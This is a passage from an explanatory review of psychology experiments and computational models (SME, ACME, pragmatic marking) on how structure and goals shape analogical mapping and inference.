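They wrote page-long, encyclopedia-style articles about imaginary creatures and machines. One described the Tams, which live on rocks and grind out minerals with their underbellies. A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly because it has used up the minerals in one spot and has to move. A grown Tam also can't feed on a new rock, because its underbelly has adapted to the old one.

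The target was an article about robots that gather data on planets with probes. It shared two key facts with the source: the robots sometimes stop using their probes, and they can't use them on a new planet. But only one of the facts had the same cause. In one version, the robots stopped because they had exhausted the data in one place, like the Tams, but couldn't work on a new planet because their delicate probes would not survive the flight. In the other, they stopped because their computers overheated, and couldn't work on a new planet because their probes had adapted to one planet, like the Tams.

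Each key fact therefore had a shared cause for half the participants and a different cause for the other half, so any greater interest in one fact would cancel out. SME's scoring illustrates the theory's prediction. With the invented numbers above, a fact with a shared cause gets 1.5 points because the causal relation above it also matches. The other fact gets only 1 because its two causes are different, so its causal relation can't match.

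Forty-eight undergraduates took part in the first experiment. Half read both articles in each of four such analogies, matched the objects and wrote about what was and wasn't analogous. They then imagined a debate in which they had to defend the claim that the two cases were analogous, and rated how well each key fact supported that claim. The other half read only the target article and rated how important each fact was to it.

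In the second experiment, Clement and Gentner removed both key facts from the target. They asked 16 students to predict one new thing about the target from the analogy, and another 16 to predict one from the target alone. Everyone then rated both missing facts as predictions. The third experiment, with 48 students and three analogies, was similar, but those who drew the analogy had to memorise the source and could not look back at it.

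| | Read both: shared cause | Read both: different cause | Target only: shared cause | Target only: different cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, rating from 1 to 7 | 6.28 | 4.88 | 5.22 | 5.31 |
| Experiment 2, share predicting the fact | 53% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Experiment 2, rating from 1 to 7 | 6.03 | 4.41 | 4.33 | 5.22 |
| Experiment 3, share predicting the fact | 53% | 22% | 11% | 7% |
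| Experiment 3, rating from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 4.89 | 4.31 | 5.39 |

People who read both articles consistently preferred the fact with the shared cause. Those who saw only the target did not, so the preference must have come from the comparison. In the third experiment, the people who saw only the target rated the other fact significantly higher, so the analogy overcame a bias in the materials.

Participants also had to choose between the two facts and explain why. In the first experiment they chose the fact with the shared cause 76 times out of 96, and in 56 of those cases they mentioned the similar cause. One wrote that neither robots nor Tams could move because both had adapted. Some of those who chose the other fact had misread the article and supplied a matching cause of their own, for instance by taking the robots to be specialised for one planet. In these cases the description seems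 to have guided the comparison and also been changed by it.

The effect was weaker when people worked from memory. With one of the three analogies in the last experiment, they predicted the two facts equally often. Clement and Gentner attribute this to poor memory for the source, since 42 per cent of participants made mistakes when tested on it, and almost all the mistakes concerned the causes. Of the 14 who made none, half predicted the fact with the shared cause and 28 per cent predicted the other. This result fits their explanation, but the group is small, and excluding the other participants upset the balance between the two versions.

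### The case against a purely pragmatic account

Gentner and Clement (1988), in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, had already used early results from this research to argue against Holyoak's 1985 chapter. They objected to what they saw as its claim that relevance to a current goal alone determines how an analogy is interpreted. They did not object to the weaker view that analogies are often about goals and plans, or to adding information about the context to structural rules.

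If this were so, they argue, nobody could understand an analogy without already having a goal for it. Yet readers of the Tams article understood one without having a problem to solve. Gentner cites Francis Bacon's remark that "All rising to a great place is by a winding stair", which makes sense even to a reader with no ambitions. Gentner and Clement add that people often interpret an analogy first and then use the interpretation to guess what the speaker wants.

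Gentner and Clement don't deny that a reader always has at least one goal, which is to understand the analogy. But they point out that this is compatible with every theory, including a purely structural one. A goal that is always present can't explain why people choose one match over another.

Gentner and Clement acknowledge that Holyoak meant his account only for problem-solving. But they object that people would then need a separate process for analogies that don't solve problems, and they think it more reasonable to assume one process for both. They also raise the difficulty about unexpected discoveries.

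Their last objection is that an analogy can fail in two ways. It can be irrelevant, as the history of the Cuban revolution would be to a sugar planter, or unsound, as a forecast of Nicaragua's harvests would be if it relied on a country with a completely different climate. If relevance alone decided what matched, these two failures would be indistinguishable.

Holyoak replied that his account had included structure all along. Gentner and Clement had noticed that he might be changing his position, and they mention in a footnote a 1987 talk in which he and Thagard took a more structural approach. Most of these objections do not affect the 1989 theory, because ACME can interpret an analogy without any labels.

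ACME still has trouble distinguishing irrelevant analogies from unsound ones, because it combines evidence and relevance in a single number, while Gentner's scheme judges them separately. In the Contras network, marking one relation as important nearly tripled the activation of Contras = Hungarians. The match then looks much better founded, although nobody has learned anything new about either group.

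### Shared causes or relevance to a goal?

Clement and Gentner describe their experiments as the first clear demonstration that matching structure determines what people map even without an outside goal. But they admit that connected facts are often the ones that matter to a goal, so we need to ask whether their materials separate connectedness from relevance to a goal.

The materials do rule out one explanation based on goals, that readers preferred whichever fact mattered more to the robots' work. Tams need minerals and robots need data, but the same fact served in both roles across the two versions. In the first experiment, people who read only about the robots also considered the two facts about equally important.

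The instructions in the second and third experiments, however, gave participants the goal of making a prediction. Anyone who wants to predict whether robots can work on a new planet has good reason to care about what stopped the Tams from moving to a new rock. The shared cause is therefore relevant to that goal under Holyoak's 1985 definition, so both theories predict the same answer.

The first experiment gives Gentner better support. Its participants wanted to defend the claim that two cases were analogous, and this goal gave them a reason to care about one fact more than the other only if they already had some idea of what makes an analogy good. They seem to have judged the analogy by shared causes. But Holyoak and Thagard could accept this result, because structure is also one of the pressures in their theory.

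It is also unclear how general the preference is. All the connected systems in these experiments were causal, so people may care about causes in particular. Clement and Gentner leave open whether facts that regularly occur together but don't depend on each other would have a similar effect. The question is still disputed. In her 2025 article, Gentner reports an argument that causal analogies need their own kind of process, because knowing causes lets people predict whether something will happen. Her side replies that analogies in mathematics and perception show the same pattern of inferences.

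More importantly for the dispute about purpose, both key facts fit the same mapping. Whichever fact a person chose, the robots corresponded to the Tams and the planets to the rocks. Clement and Gentner designed the articles this way to avoid biasing the choice. As a result, the experiments show which shared facts people select, but not how they decide between rival correspondences. The experiments also don't show when systematicity acts. Clement and Gentner say it could guide the search for matches or help people judge matches they have already found.

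They did not vary the goal either. They could have given two groups the same article, asking one to plan the robots' move to another planet and the other to keep the robots working where they were. If the first group chose the fact about new planets even when its cause didn't match, relevance to the goal would have outweighed shared structure. Testing whether the goal also changed the mapping would require articles with at least two possible counterparts for the robots. Spellman and Holyoak later set up this kind of choice with other materials.

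## Experiments in which the goal changes the mapping

In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) counted their Los Angeles students' answers and showed that several elements in the comparison of the Gulf War with the Second World War each have two good matches.

### Two consistent mappings of one war

Their main analysis covers 42 of the 122 students who tried the task. About half of the others gave Bush no partner at all. The 42 divided like this:

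| | United States = wartime United States | United States = Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush = Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush = Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Of the 42 students, 34 gave one of the two consistent mappings. Their match for the United States also affected how they matched other countries. Of the students who matched the United States with its wartime self, 16 also matched Saudi Arabia with a country, and half of these chose Great Britain. None of the 7 who matched the United States with Great Britain chose Great Britain for Saudi Arabia, and most of them chose France. Spellman and Holyoak compare the analogy to a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions, with all its corners changing together.

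They then tried to get other students to mix the two mappings. Each of 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but selective. One emphasized Churchill's leadership and American supplies, to encourage students to match Bush with Churchill but the United States with itself. The histories did influence the answers, but of the 50 students who matched Bush and the United States with one partner each from the table above, 44 still matched Bush with the leader of the country they had matched with the United States.

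The histories changed the description of the source, and everyone had the same task, so this did not test purpose. The last study in the 1992 paper came closer to doing so. It used science-fiction stories about Captain Krick, who explores planets for a Federation. On one planet he finds Anthar, a prosperous country with a compassionate President. Another planet has two countries, rich Grandus and poor Minutus. In one version of the story, a cruel dictator rules Grandus and a kind king rules Minutus, so Anthar resembles Grandus in wealth and Minutus in government.

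ACME gave these two matches activations of .59 and .57, which amounts to accepting both, but nearly all the students chose only one. The researchers could classify 22 students' answers for Anthar and its President. Of these students, 13 matched Anthar with Grandus and 9 matched it with Minutus. Spellman and Holyoak suspected that different students had paid attention to different facts. If so, a goal that directs people's attention should also change their answers.

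### A trading partner or a new member?

In the first of three experiments published in 1996, Spellman and Holyoak gave nearly the same stories to 116 students, with an evil Emperor in place of the dictator. Some read that Krick would have to recommend whether to trade with each country. A good trading partner had things the Federation wanted and wanted things the Federation had, and its humanitarian record didn't matter. Others read that he would have to recommend whether to invite each country to become a trial member. A good member was open to foreign ideas and respected all forms of life. A control group read about both decisions.

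The students rated each country from −3 to 3 for the decision they had been given. As trading partners, Anthar averaged 1.59, Grandus 0.38 and Minutus −1.14. As members, Anthar averaged 2.03, Grandus −2.12 and Minutus 1.88. The goals therefore made different similarities matter, as intended.

Everyone then turned to the same page, which asked for the most natural match or matches for Anthar, its President and three others. The researchers excluded 12 people, most of whom had given only countries as matches, which left 104.

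| Goal | Anthar = Grandus | Anthar = Minutus | Other or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade (37 people) | 54% | 19% | 27% |
| Membership (33 people) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Both (34 people) | 50% | 35% | 15% |

Everyone got the same descriptions of the three countries, but the preferred match reversed depending on the goal. A difference this large between the trade and membership groups would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

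The goal had less influence on how people matched the leaders. Of the 100 people who gave the President a partner, 78 chose the kind King of Minutus. About 44 people matched the President's country, Anthar, with Grandus, and only 26 did not match the President with the King. At least 18 people therefore matched the President with the King but his country with Grandus, a crossed answer that had been so rare with the Gulf War. People still relied on structure when they had little other information. They were told only who had appointed each diplomat, and of those who matched the President with the King, 61 matched the President's Ambassador with the King's envoy and just 9 with the Emperor's.

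### Removing facts or weakening them

Gentner's theory can explain the reversal for Anthar. Perhaps the people thinking about trade dropped the Emperor's cruelty and the King's kindness from their descriptions, then matched the remaining facts by structure alone. Under this explanation, which Spellman and Holyoak call the *filter* hypothesis, a goal removes every irrelevant fact before the mapping begins.

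Their own theory suggests *filter-attenuation*, in which a goal reduces the influence of irrelevant facts without necessarily removing them. Both names come from research on attention. In 1958 Donald Broadbent proposed that people filter out what they are not attending to, and in 1964 Anne Treisman proposed that they only weaken it.

Both hypotheses predict that a trader will prefer Grandus, so this preference can't decide between them. They differ on what happens to facts unrelated to trade. If a person removes those facts, they can't affect the match, but if the person only gives them less weight, they should still have some effect, especially when the relevant facts leave two partners tied. To show that a goal acts during the mapping, Spellman and Holyoak therefore had to show that irrelevant facts also affect the mapping.

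This is good evidence against a complete filter, but an imperfect filter could also let some irrelevant facts through. The argument for attenuation is stronger if relevant and irrelevant facts combine to decide a single match. SME could then produce the result only if something outside it had changed the descriptions, because a statement is either in SME's input or not.

### Economic aid and military aid

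For their second experiment, Spellman and Holyoak invented two more planets. On one, wealthy Afflu gives economic aid to Barebrute, which is poor but has a strong army and gives military aid to Compak. On the other, Grainwell gives economic aid to Hungerall, while Millpower gives military aid to Mightless. Barebrute is the ambiguous country because it receives economic aid, like Hungerall, and gives military aid, like Millpower.

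The researchers set the goal by asking for policy recommendations. One group recommended only economic policies and another only military ones. Two more groups made both kinds of recommendation, but one considered only Hungerall on the second planet and the other considered only Millpower. A control group considered everything. The table shows which match for Barebrute each group preferred, based on the 159 people whose answers the researchers used.

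| Focus | Hungerall | Millpower | Equal | Other or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military relations (31 people) | 29% | 65% | 0% | 6% |
| Economic relations (35 people) | 43% | 35% | 17% | 6% |
| Millpower (31 people) | 16% | 61% | 10% | 13% |
| Hungerall (34 people) | 44% | 38% | 3% | 15% |
| Everything (28 people) | 36% | 43% | 18% | 4% |

When the results of the two groups that encouraged each match are combined, people chose the encouraged partner more often than chance would predict, but most of this effect came from the military side. With a focus on military relations or on Millpower, 39 of the 53 people who preferred one of the two rivals chose Millpower. With a focus on economic relations or on Hungerall, only 30 of 55 chose Hungerall, barely more than half. The economic goals therefore weakened the preference for Millpower but did not create a clear one for Hungerall.

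The goals made no significant difference to how participants matched Afflu and Compak, each of which has only one good partner. About 90 per cent of every group matched Afflu with Grainwell and Compak with Mightless, as expected if goals exert the soft pressure that Holyoak and Thagard describe.

To test whether irrelevant facts still influenced the matches, the researchers had half the students work in the other direction, choosing a partner for each of the four countries on the second planet. These students could use Barebrute twice without writing two names on one line. In the control group, 8 of 16 did so. Among the 68 who had one of the four narrower goals, 32 per cent matched both Hungerall and Millpower with Barebrute. They tended to rate themselves happier with the match that suited their goal. Spellman and Holyoak concluded that these students had used both relevant and irrelevant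 facts but given more weight to the relevant ones.

This conclusion depends on why students gave Barebrute two matches. They might have held one mapping in which Barebrute had two partners, or they might have reported pieces of two separate one-to-one mappings, one economic and one military. The same two explanations are possible for the students who matched Kuwait with several countries.

Krawczyk, Holyoak and Hummel (2005), in *The One-to-One Constraint in Analogical Mapping and Inference*, explain how to tell whether someone has made a single mapping or two separate ones. Suppose the source is "Iraq invaded Kuwait but was driven out" and the target contains two invasions, Russia's of Afghanistan and Argentina's of the Falkland Islands. Someone who gave Iraq and Kuwait two partners each in a single mapping might infer that Russia was driven out of the Falklands, but someone with two separate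 mappings would not mix the invasions.

Arthur Markman had looked for such mixed inferences in 1997, using stories about university departments, and found almost none. But most people would find his mixed statements odd in any context. In one, a department hired assistants because a different department had won grants. When Krawczyk and colleagues asked 30 students to rate the plausibility of the statements without any analogy, the mixed ones averaged 3.22 out of 10 and the consistent ones 6.72.

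Krawczyk and colleagues therefore ran a new test with invented animals, in which mixed and consistent inferences were equally plausible. Some species on one planet shared one trait with each of two species on another. The 32 students often reported double matches, but when they predicted how an animal's neighbours and competitors would behave, they did not combine behaviour from the two matching species. The researchers concluded that double matches seem to come from several separate mappings.

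If this also holds for Barebrute, the students still didn't discard the irrelevant facts, because they used them to form a second mapping. But they may not have weighed relevant and irrelevant facts together within one mapping, as attenuation requires.

### Setting the goal after the reading

Another weakness of the first two experiments is that students learned the goal before they read about the planets, so it could have shaped their descriptions from the start. In the third experiment, Spellman and Holyoak had 128 students at the University of Texas read both cases before learning which part would matter. The researchers also asked the students for a single partner for each character, so that the result would not depend on double matches.

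The students pretended to be soap-opera writers suing a rival show for stealing their plot. In their own show, Professor Peter is the boss of a young researcher, Mary. He loves her, and he has cheated his brother out of an inheritance. In the rival show, Nancy is John's boss and John loves her, while David is Lisa's boss and Lisa loves him. In one version, the two women have also cheated the men out of inheritances, which gives Peter four possible counterparts in the rival show.

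| Possible partner for Peter | Is the boss | Is in love | Cheated a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy | yes | no | yes |
| David | yes | no | no |
| Lisa | no | yes | yes |
| John | no | yes | no |

After reading both plots, the students learned that a judge had heard about the rival show's next episode, which was "just like" one of two recent episodes of their own show. In one, Peter takes credit for Mary's research, and in the other, he begs her to let him spend the night. The students wrote down what they thought would happen in the rival episode and to whom, then matched the characters of the two shows on the next page.

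When the work episode is relevant, students who filter out everything else should find Nancy and David equally good matches for Peter, because both are bosses. If students only give the cheating less weight, it can still break the tie in Nancy's favour. When the romantic episode is relevant, the cheating should favour Lisa over John in the same way. In half the booklets the men were the cheats, which reversed these predictions, so a general preference for matching Peter with a man or a woman could not produce the result.

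| | Writing the episode (107 people) | Matching the characters (88 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the relevant relation | 97% | 72% |
| Followed the cheating | 53% | 65% |

Choosing at random would give about 50 per cent in every cell. When people wrote the episode, the goal almost completely determined which characters they used, and the cheating had no reliable effect. When they matched the characters, the relevant relation and the cheating both had significant effects. Attenuation predicts this combination of results.

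A mixture of two kinds of students, some who removed every irrelevant fact and others who removed none, could produce averages like these only if some students were also guessing or making mistakes. Students who removed nothing would ignore the goal and follow the cheating every time, because Nancy and Lisa each share two relations with Peter and the others share one. Without guesses or mistakes, everyone who went against the goal would belong to this group and should have followed the cheating. But the preference for following the cheating was about as strong among the 25 people who went against the goal as among the 63 who followed it.

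Spellman and Holyoak had run an earlier version with 96 students in Los Angeles, published in 1993. The writing task gave much the same result, with 88 per cent using characters that suited the relevant relation and 2 per cent using those that suited the other one. In the matching task, the cheating had a clear effect, by 55 per cent to 25, but the effect of the goal, 49 per cent to 31, fell just short of statistical significance. Students strongly preferred matches based on work whichever episode was relevant, so the researchers added sentences to strengthen the romantic plot for the 1996 version. The goal then had a significant effect on the matching, though 65 per cent still matched by work.

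### Goals as inhibition in ACME

In the original ACME, marking an element as important adds support to its correspondences. In 1993, Spellman and Holyoak changed the pragmatic unit so that it instead inhibits all correspondences except those of the important statements and the objects and predicates in them. This avoids computational problems that arise if a program can favour relevant facts only by exciting them. It also fits evidence from other tasks that people pay selective attention partly by inhibiting what they want to ignore.

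The strength of this inhibition determines whether ACME weakens a fact or effectively removes it. Consider a unit that matches "cheats" in one show with "cheats" in the other. Because the words are identical, it gets .005 of support from the semantic unit. In these runs the decay rate was .005 and the lowest possible activation was −.3. If *p* is the strength of the pragmatic inhibition and the unit has no other links, the updating rule makes it settle at

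*a* = (.005 − .3*p*) / (.01 + *p*).

Without inhibition, *a* is .50. With *p* = .005, the value that the researchers used for matching tasks, it falls to .23, and the unit still supports the correspondences it is linked to, but less strongly. With *p* = .04, their value for writing the episode, it falls to −.14. A unit below zero has no effect on its neighbours, so attenuation this strong has the same effect as filtering the fact out.

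The results were less neat for the full soap-opera network, which represented the 1993 version of the experiment with 4,037 units and 146,718 links. Under either strong or weak inhibition, it selected the partner for Peter who fitted both the goal and the cheating, whereas the students who wrote an episode showed no reliable preference based on the cheating. To compare the two settings, the researchers added a tiny bias (.0001) towards a partner who was not a cheat, as a stand-in for the variability of human thinking. The bias then determined the choice under strong inhibition, but the cheating still determined it under weak inhibition.

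The program therefore reproduced the difference between the two tasks, but the researchers had chosen stronger inhibition for the writing task because it required people to concentrate on one kind of relation. This assumption is reasonable, but they already knew that the goal had a stronger effect on that task. The runs show that changing one number can account for both results, but not that the theory predicted how large the difference would be.

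ACME also reproduced the reversal for Anthar. In 1996, Spellman and Holyoak got activations of .66 for Grandus and .36 for Minutus with the trade goal, and .40 for Grandus and .65 for Minutus with the membership goal. When both goals mattered, the activations were almost equal, at .55 and .54, though students in the corresponding group preferred Grandus by 50 per cent to 35.

The program matched the students less closely for Barebrute. When economic relations were important, its activation was clearly higher for Hungerall than for Millpower (.53 to .32), while the students favored Hungerall only slightly. When everything was important, activation was still higher for Hungerall (.46 to .40), but slightly more students chose Millpower. The researchers interpret only the order of the activations, not their size. By that standard, the program matched the students in all four groups with a narrower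 goal, but not in the control group.

They also kept each pair of descriptions the same under every goal and changed only which statements counted as important, so they could not have rewritten the descriptions to suit each result. But they still had to classify the statements about the planets by hand, marking 68 as concerning trade and 95 as concerning membership.

### What a before-and-after account can still explain

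Spellman and Holyoak admit that other explanations remain possible, particularly for the first two experiments. A student thinking about trade might infer while reading that Anthar, which has spare food, would make a good trading partner. Similar thoughts about Grandus would give the two descriptions more in common before the mapping began. Alternatively, the goal might act after the mapping, if a student found both matches for Anthar equally good, remembered that the task was about trade, and reported only Grandus.

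In the third experiment, students read both plots before they learned the goal, so they are less likely to have added such thoughts while reading. But they could look back at the stories while they answered, so a student could have reread the plots with the judge's episode in mind and formed a new description of each character before matching them.

The cheating may also have been relevant. The instructions for writing the episode told students to consider all the relationships between the characters, including the inheritances. The matching page then said that the judge wanted to know how the characters were alike, as further evidence of plagiarism. Any shared detail helps to prove plagiarism, so the cheating was relevant to this new task.

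A defender of Gentner's theory could therefore say that the students filtered out the cheating while they wrote the episode and brought it back when the question changed. They might still have preferred the relevant relation because they were repeating the characters they had just written about. This explanation needs more steps than attenuation, but the materials don't rule it out.

The exclusions also limit what we can conclude from the percentages. Of the 128 students, 21 wrote an episode that the researchers could not use or that involved two sets of characters, and another 19 gave Peter and Mary partners who did not belong together. The 63 people who followed the relevant relation when matching are 72 per cent of the 88 who remained, but only 49 per cent of all 128. The result therefore applies to people who gave a coherent mapping and doesn't show how a goal affects people who found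 the analogy confusing.

Spellman and Holyoak concede that some combination of processes before and after the mapping could explain any pattern of matches, but they prefer their own explanation because it is simpler. From the writing task to the matching task, the influence of the goal fell while the influence of the cheating rose. If people had merely become more sensitive to relations in general, both influences should have risen. Weaker inhibition of irrelevant facts explains both changes.

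This is a good argument from simplicity, but it doesn't rule out a role for changed descriptions, and Holyoak and Thagard's theory doesn't require ruling it out. A person's goal could change the descriptions and also affect the matching. The 2026 article *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* likewise says that a person's reason for comparing two cases may change both how they represent the cases and how they map one onto the other.

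### What happens to the facts a person ignores

If people suppress irrelevant facts when they draw an analogy, doing so should take effort. By 2010 psychologists had evidence that drawing analogies depends on resisting distraction, but less evidence about how people select the relations that suit a goal. In *Executive Control in Analogical Mapping*, Chuderska (2010) therefore varied the demands on both processes, and on working memory, in a single picture-matching task.

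Suppression might also leave traces in memory. Stilwell and Markman (2001), in *The Fate of Irrelevant Information in Analogical Mapping*, tested this with pairs of pictures. In one pair, a pig makes a mess in the top scene and a baby makes a mess in the bottom one, so the pig corresponds to the baby. The pig's snout and ears are irrelevant to this match. The top scene also contains a helicopter, which has no counterpart. Stilwell and Markman proposed that people comparing the scenes "pack away" details such as the snout, which makes them harder to access without erasing them.

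Students rated how similar the scenes in each pair were and gave the pair a title. Later they did two tasks, in either order. In one they recalled their titles, which should remind them of the match between the scenes. In the other they listed the visible features of an object such as the pig, which should bring back the details they had set aside. Finally they saw either the pig or the helicopter on its own and wrote down whatever they remembered about its scene. The analysis covers 128 of the 172 students because the other 44 had not followed the instructions.

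When students listed the pig's features before recalling the titles, they remembered something about the scene on 70 per cent of trials with the pig as a reminder and 39 per cent with the helicopter. When they listed the pig's features after recalling the titles, the figures were 58 and 51 per cent, and the two objects no longer differed significantly in how much students remembered. Listing the helicopter's features had no such effect. Stilwell and Markman argue that the pig reminds people of the scene through its role in the match, and that thinking about its snout and ears interferes with this.

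These results fit attenuation better than complete removal, because the students could still list the details. They also suggest that ignoring a detail can be a result of the mapping as well as a preparation for it, since people wouldn't know which of the pig's features were irrelevant until they had matched it with the baby. But the evidence is indirect, because the study measured what people remembered, not which objects they matched. It also counted a detail as "irrelevant" if it played no part in the shared relation, whatever the person's goal. And everyone compared the scenes to rate their similarity, so the study doesn't show whether people with different goals would ignore different details.

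## From a goal to a useful inference

People usually match two cases to learn something new about one of them. Markman (1997), in *Constraints on Analogical Inference*, describes the most general way to get a new statement from a mapping, a method that Holyoak and two colleagues had named *copying with substitution and generation*.

In Markman's example, the source is an English department whose faculty won research grants, which caused them to hire research assistants. The target is a Computer Science department, and we know only that its faculty have won grants too. The mapping pairs the two faculties, the grants, and the relation of winning them. To draw an inference, we copy the facts connected to the matched parts of the source, replacing the English faculty with the Computer Science faculty. The relations "cause" and "hire" have no counterparts in the target, so we copy them unchanged.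 The research assistants have no counterparts either, so we generate some. This gives the candidate inference that the grants will cause the Computer Science faculty to hire research assistants.

Unfortunately, this procedure will copy almost anything. Suppose the English faculty also quarrel and avoid their offices as a result. The same steps then predict that the computer scientists will quarrel and avoid their offices. If the English faculty read a lot of Chaucer, the procedure also predicts that the computer scientists will read a lot of Chaucer.

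Systematicity removes most of these inferences. The grants match, so the research assistants carry over, but nothing in the target matches the quarrels or the Chaucer. Markman tested this with 32 people, who imagined a dean moving to a new college and using her experience of three old departments to predict what would happen in two new ones. For each fact about a new department, one consequence at the old college had a matching cause, and five others did not. People made an average of 0.52 predictions with a matching cause and 0.22 without one, although copying at random would have produced five times as many without one as with one. Of the 28 predictions without a matching cause, 17 came from a single fact, the small size of a department. Many people seem to have thought that a small faculty would itself lead to overcrowded courses.

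For each fact, they also made an average of 0.56 predictions that came from neither college's description, for instance that a quarrelsome department would find it hard to hire. Over two-fifths of their predictions therefore did not come from the source, even though Markman had asked them to reason from past experience.

Systematicity doesn't depend on what the dean wants to know. If the computer scientists win grants and also quarrel, both inferences are equally well supported, but only the one about research assistants helps her draw up a budget. She could ignore the other one. The problem is harder when the useful inference depends on a mapping other than the one with the most shared structure.

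### Starting from the question

Forbus and Oblinger, in *Making SME greedy and pragmatic* (1990), dealt with this problem while making SME faster. The original program built every consistent interpretation of an analogy, which could mean thousands of interpretations and days of computing. Their version starts with the partial mapping that has the highest structural score, then goes through the rest in descending order, adding each one unless it conflicts with those already chosen. This *greedy* method can miss the best interpretation, but it did so in only 4 of the 56 analogies they tried.

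With the original program, a user could search all the interpretations for one with a useful inference. A program that builds only one or two might never build the useful one, so Forbus and Oblinger added *pragmatic marking*, which directs the merging towards a question.

They illustrate it with a design program that has designed a still and is now working on a recycling plant. In the still, liquid coolant flows through a pipe to a sump because the pressure is higher in the still than in the sump. A wider pipe increases the flow. The coolant also gives off alcohol vapour, which someone can detect by holding litmus paper near the sump. Real litmus responds to acids and alkalis, but the example doesn't depend on the chemistry. In the recycling plant, heat flows from hot liquid waste, the effluent, through a heat exchanger to a cooler heat sink. The effluent contains strontium and gives off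 radiation.

The two descriptions can be matched in two ways. If the flows correspond, the coolant corresponds to the heat and the still to the effluent. If the emissions correspond, the coolant corresponds to the effluent. A one-to-one mapping can't include both matches, because the coolant would then correspond to both the heat and the effluent.

The user chooses a statement in the target as the goal, such as "it is detectable that the effluent gives off radiation". By this point SME has found its local matches and grouped them into partial mappings, without using the goal. Marking then proceeds as follows:

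1. It finds every local match that involves the goal statement. If there are none, the comparison can't answer the question.
2. It keeps any partial mapping that shares a correspondence with one of these matches.
3. It also keeps a partial mapping that shares none, if it belongs to the same larger structure in the source and doesn't contradict the goal's match.
4. It drops the other partial mappings and merges those that remain, highest score first.

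| Question | How can someone detect the radiation? | How can someone increase the heat flow? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects matched | coolant = effluent, alcohol vapour = radiation | coolant = heat, still = effluent, sump = heat sink, pipe = heat exchanger |
| Correspondences | 4 | 10 |
| Structural score | 2.5 | 4.375 |
| Main inference | Hold something sensitive to radiation near the effluent's container | Enlarge the heat exchanger or cool the heat sink |

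The inference about detection uses copying, substitution and generation. The plant has no litmus paper, so the program generates an unknown object that is sensitive to radiation as litmus is to the vapour. An engineer still has to find out what that object might be.

Without a goal, SME would choose the mapping based on flow, which scores much higher but does not help detect radiation. A program that added a bonus for relevance to the structural score would need a bonus of more than 1.875 to choose the other mapping, and a larger one if the two descriptions contained more about flow. Marking avoids the need to set such a number because it excludes the flow mapping from the comparison.

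### Does ACME need to know the answer in advance?

Forbus and Oblinger argue that neither of ACME's main ways of representing a purpose would work here. The program can't strengthen a correspondence for the fact worth carrying over, the one about litmus paper, because that fact has no counterpart in the plant. Putting a query into the target would require knowing the form of the missing fact, and they say that if we knew that, "we wouldn't need analogy to solve the problem".

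This overstates the case, because someone who asks how to detect radiation knows that the answer will be a way of detecting radiation, but not what that way is. Marking needs the same sort of knowledge, because the user has to write the goal into the target in terms that match the source. If the coder had written "measurable" for the plant and "detectable" for the still, SME would have found no match for the goal and stopped. ACME's user could also label "detectable" IMPORTANT without mentioning litmus, and this would favour matching the coolant with the effluent. The larger structure about flow might still determine the mapping, since the label favours a match but doesn't force it.

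The objection is stronger for building the answer. In the still, detection depends on three conditions together: the paper is sensitive to the vapour, the coolant is in the sump, and someone holds the paper close to the sump. ACME searches for matches for elements already in the target. Keane (1994), in *Adaptation as a Selection Constraint On Analogical Mapping*, points out that ACME can't form an extended set of inferences without an additional mechanism or a dummy predicate in the target for each inference. With dummy predicates, a user would have to supply the right number before knowing how many conditions there were. This is close to what Forbus and Oblinger mean by specifying the form of the answer in advance.

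### Is marking part of the mapping?

Marking acts after the program finds local matches and before it has an overall mapping. The descriptions are the same for both questions, but marking changes which objects correspond. Merging is part of the mapping in SME, so marking puts a goal inside the mapping, where Spellman and Holyoak also put it. Forbus and Oblinger nevertheless present marking as a filter and consider it consistent with Gentner's theory.

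A defender of Gentner could reply that marking only saves time. The original SME would have built both interpretations without a goal, and the user could have picked one afterwards. The outcome in this example would be much the same, so we could not tell from the correspondences people report which procedure they had followed.

A more useful difference between the programs is how they combine the goal with structure. With marking, the goal determines which partial mappings can compete, but structure alone determines their scores, so relevance can't make a poor match look well founded, as it can in ACME.

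Marking also leaves in some irrelevant facts. In the question about radiation, the fact that both liquids have flat tops survives the second step because it, too, pairs the coolant with the effluent. Suppose we apply the same rule to Spellman and Holyoak's soap-opera experiment, with the two statements about who is whose boss in the rival show as the goals. Peter's matches with Nancy and with David both survive, since Nancy and David are both bosses. The match between Peter's cheating and Nancy's also survives, because it pairs the same two people. Lisa's cheating drops out because she is nobody's boss. Nancy therefore gets the highest total, and the irrelevant fact that she cheats breaks her tie with David, as it often did for the students.

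That experiment is therefore much weaker evidence against SME with marking than against a complete filter. But marking can't explain why some students went against the goal, unless they made mistakes.

### Deriving relevance from a purpose

Marking begins with descriptions that already contain the right facts. For example, someone chose to record that litmus paper detects the vapour and to leave out the colour of the still. The computer scientist Smadar Kedar-Cabelli wanted a program to do more of this selection itself. In *Purpose-Directed Analogy*, Kedar-Cabelli (1985) objects that under systematicity a program should map a causal system, but the principle doesn't specify which one. The sun's attraction for the planets is the right system to map when explaining the atom, but it doesn't help explain why Romeo calls Juliet the sun.

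Her method starts with a purpose, which in her main example is drinking hot liquids from a cup. The program has to decide whether a styrofoam cup suits that purpose, by analogy with a ceramic mug. It first retrieves the mug as a typical example, then explains how the mug serves the purpose. A planner works out the actions that lead to drinking, and each action places requirements on a cup. General rules about objects connect these requirements to the mug's features.

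| Action | What the cup must allow | What provides it in the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Pour in the liquid | It can contain the liquid | Open cylinder |
| Keep it there for a while | It doesn't leak, cool quickly or tip over | Ceramic material, flat bottom |
| Grasp the cup | A person can hold it while it is hot | Handle, ceramic material |
| Pick it up | It is light and stable | Weight of six ounces, flat bottom |
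| Drink | The liquid is within reach | Open cylinder |

The mug's description also includes its colour, manufacturer and serial number. No step of the explanation uses these details, so the analogy leaves them out without anyone having to label them unimportant.

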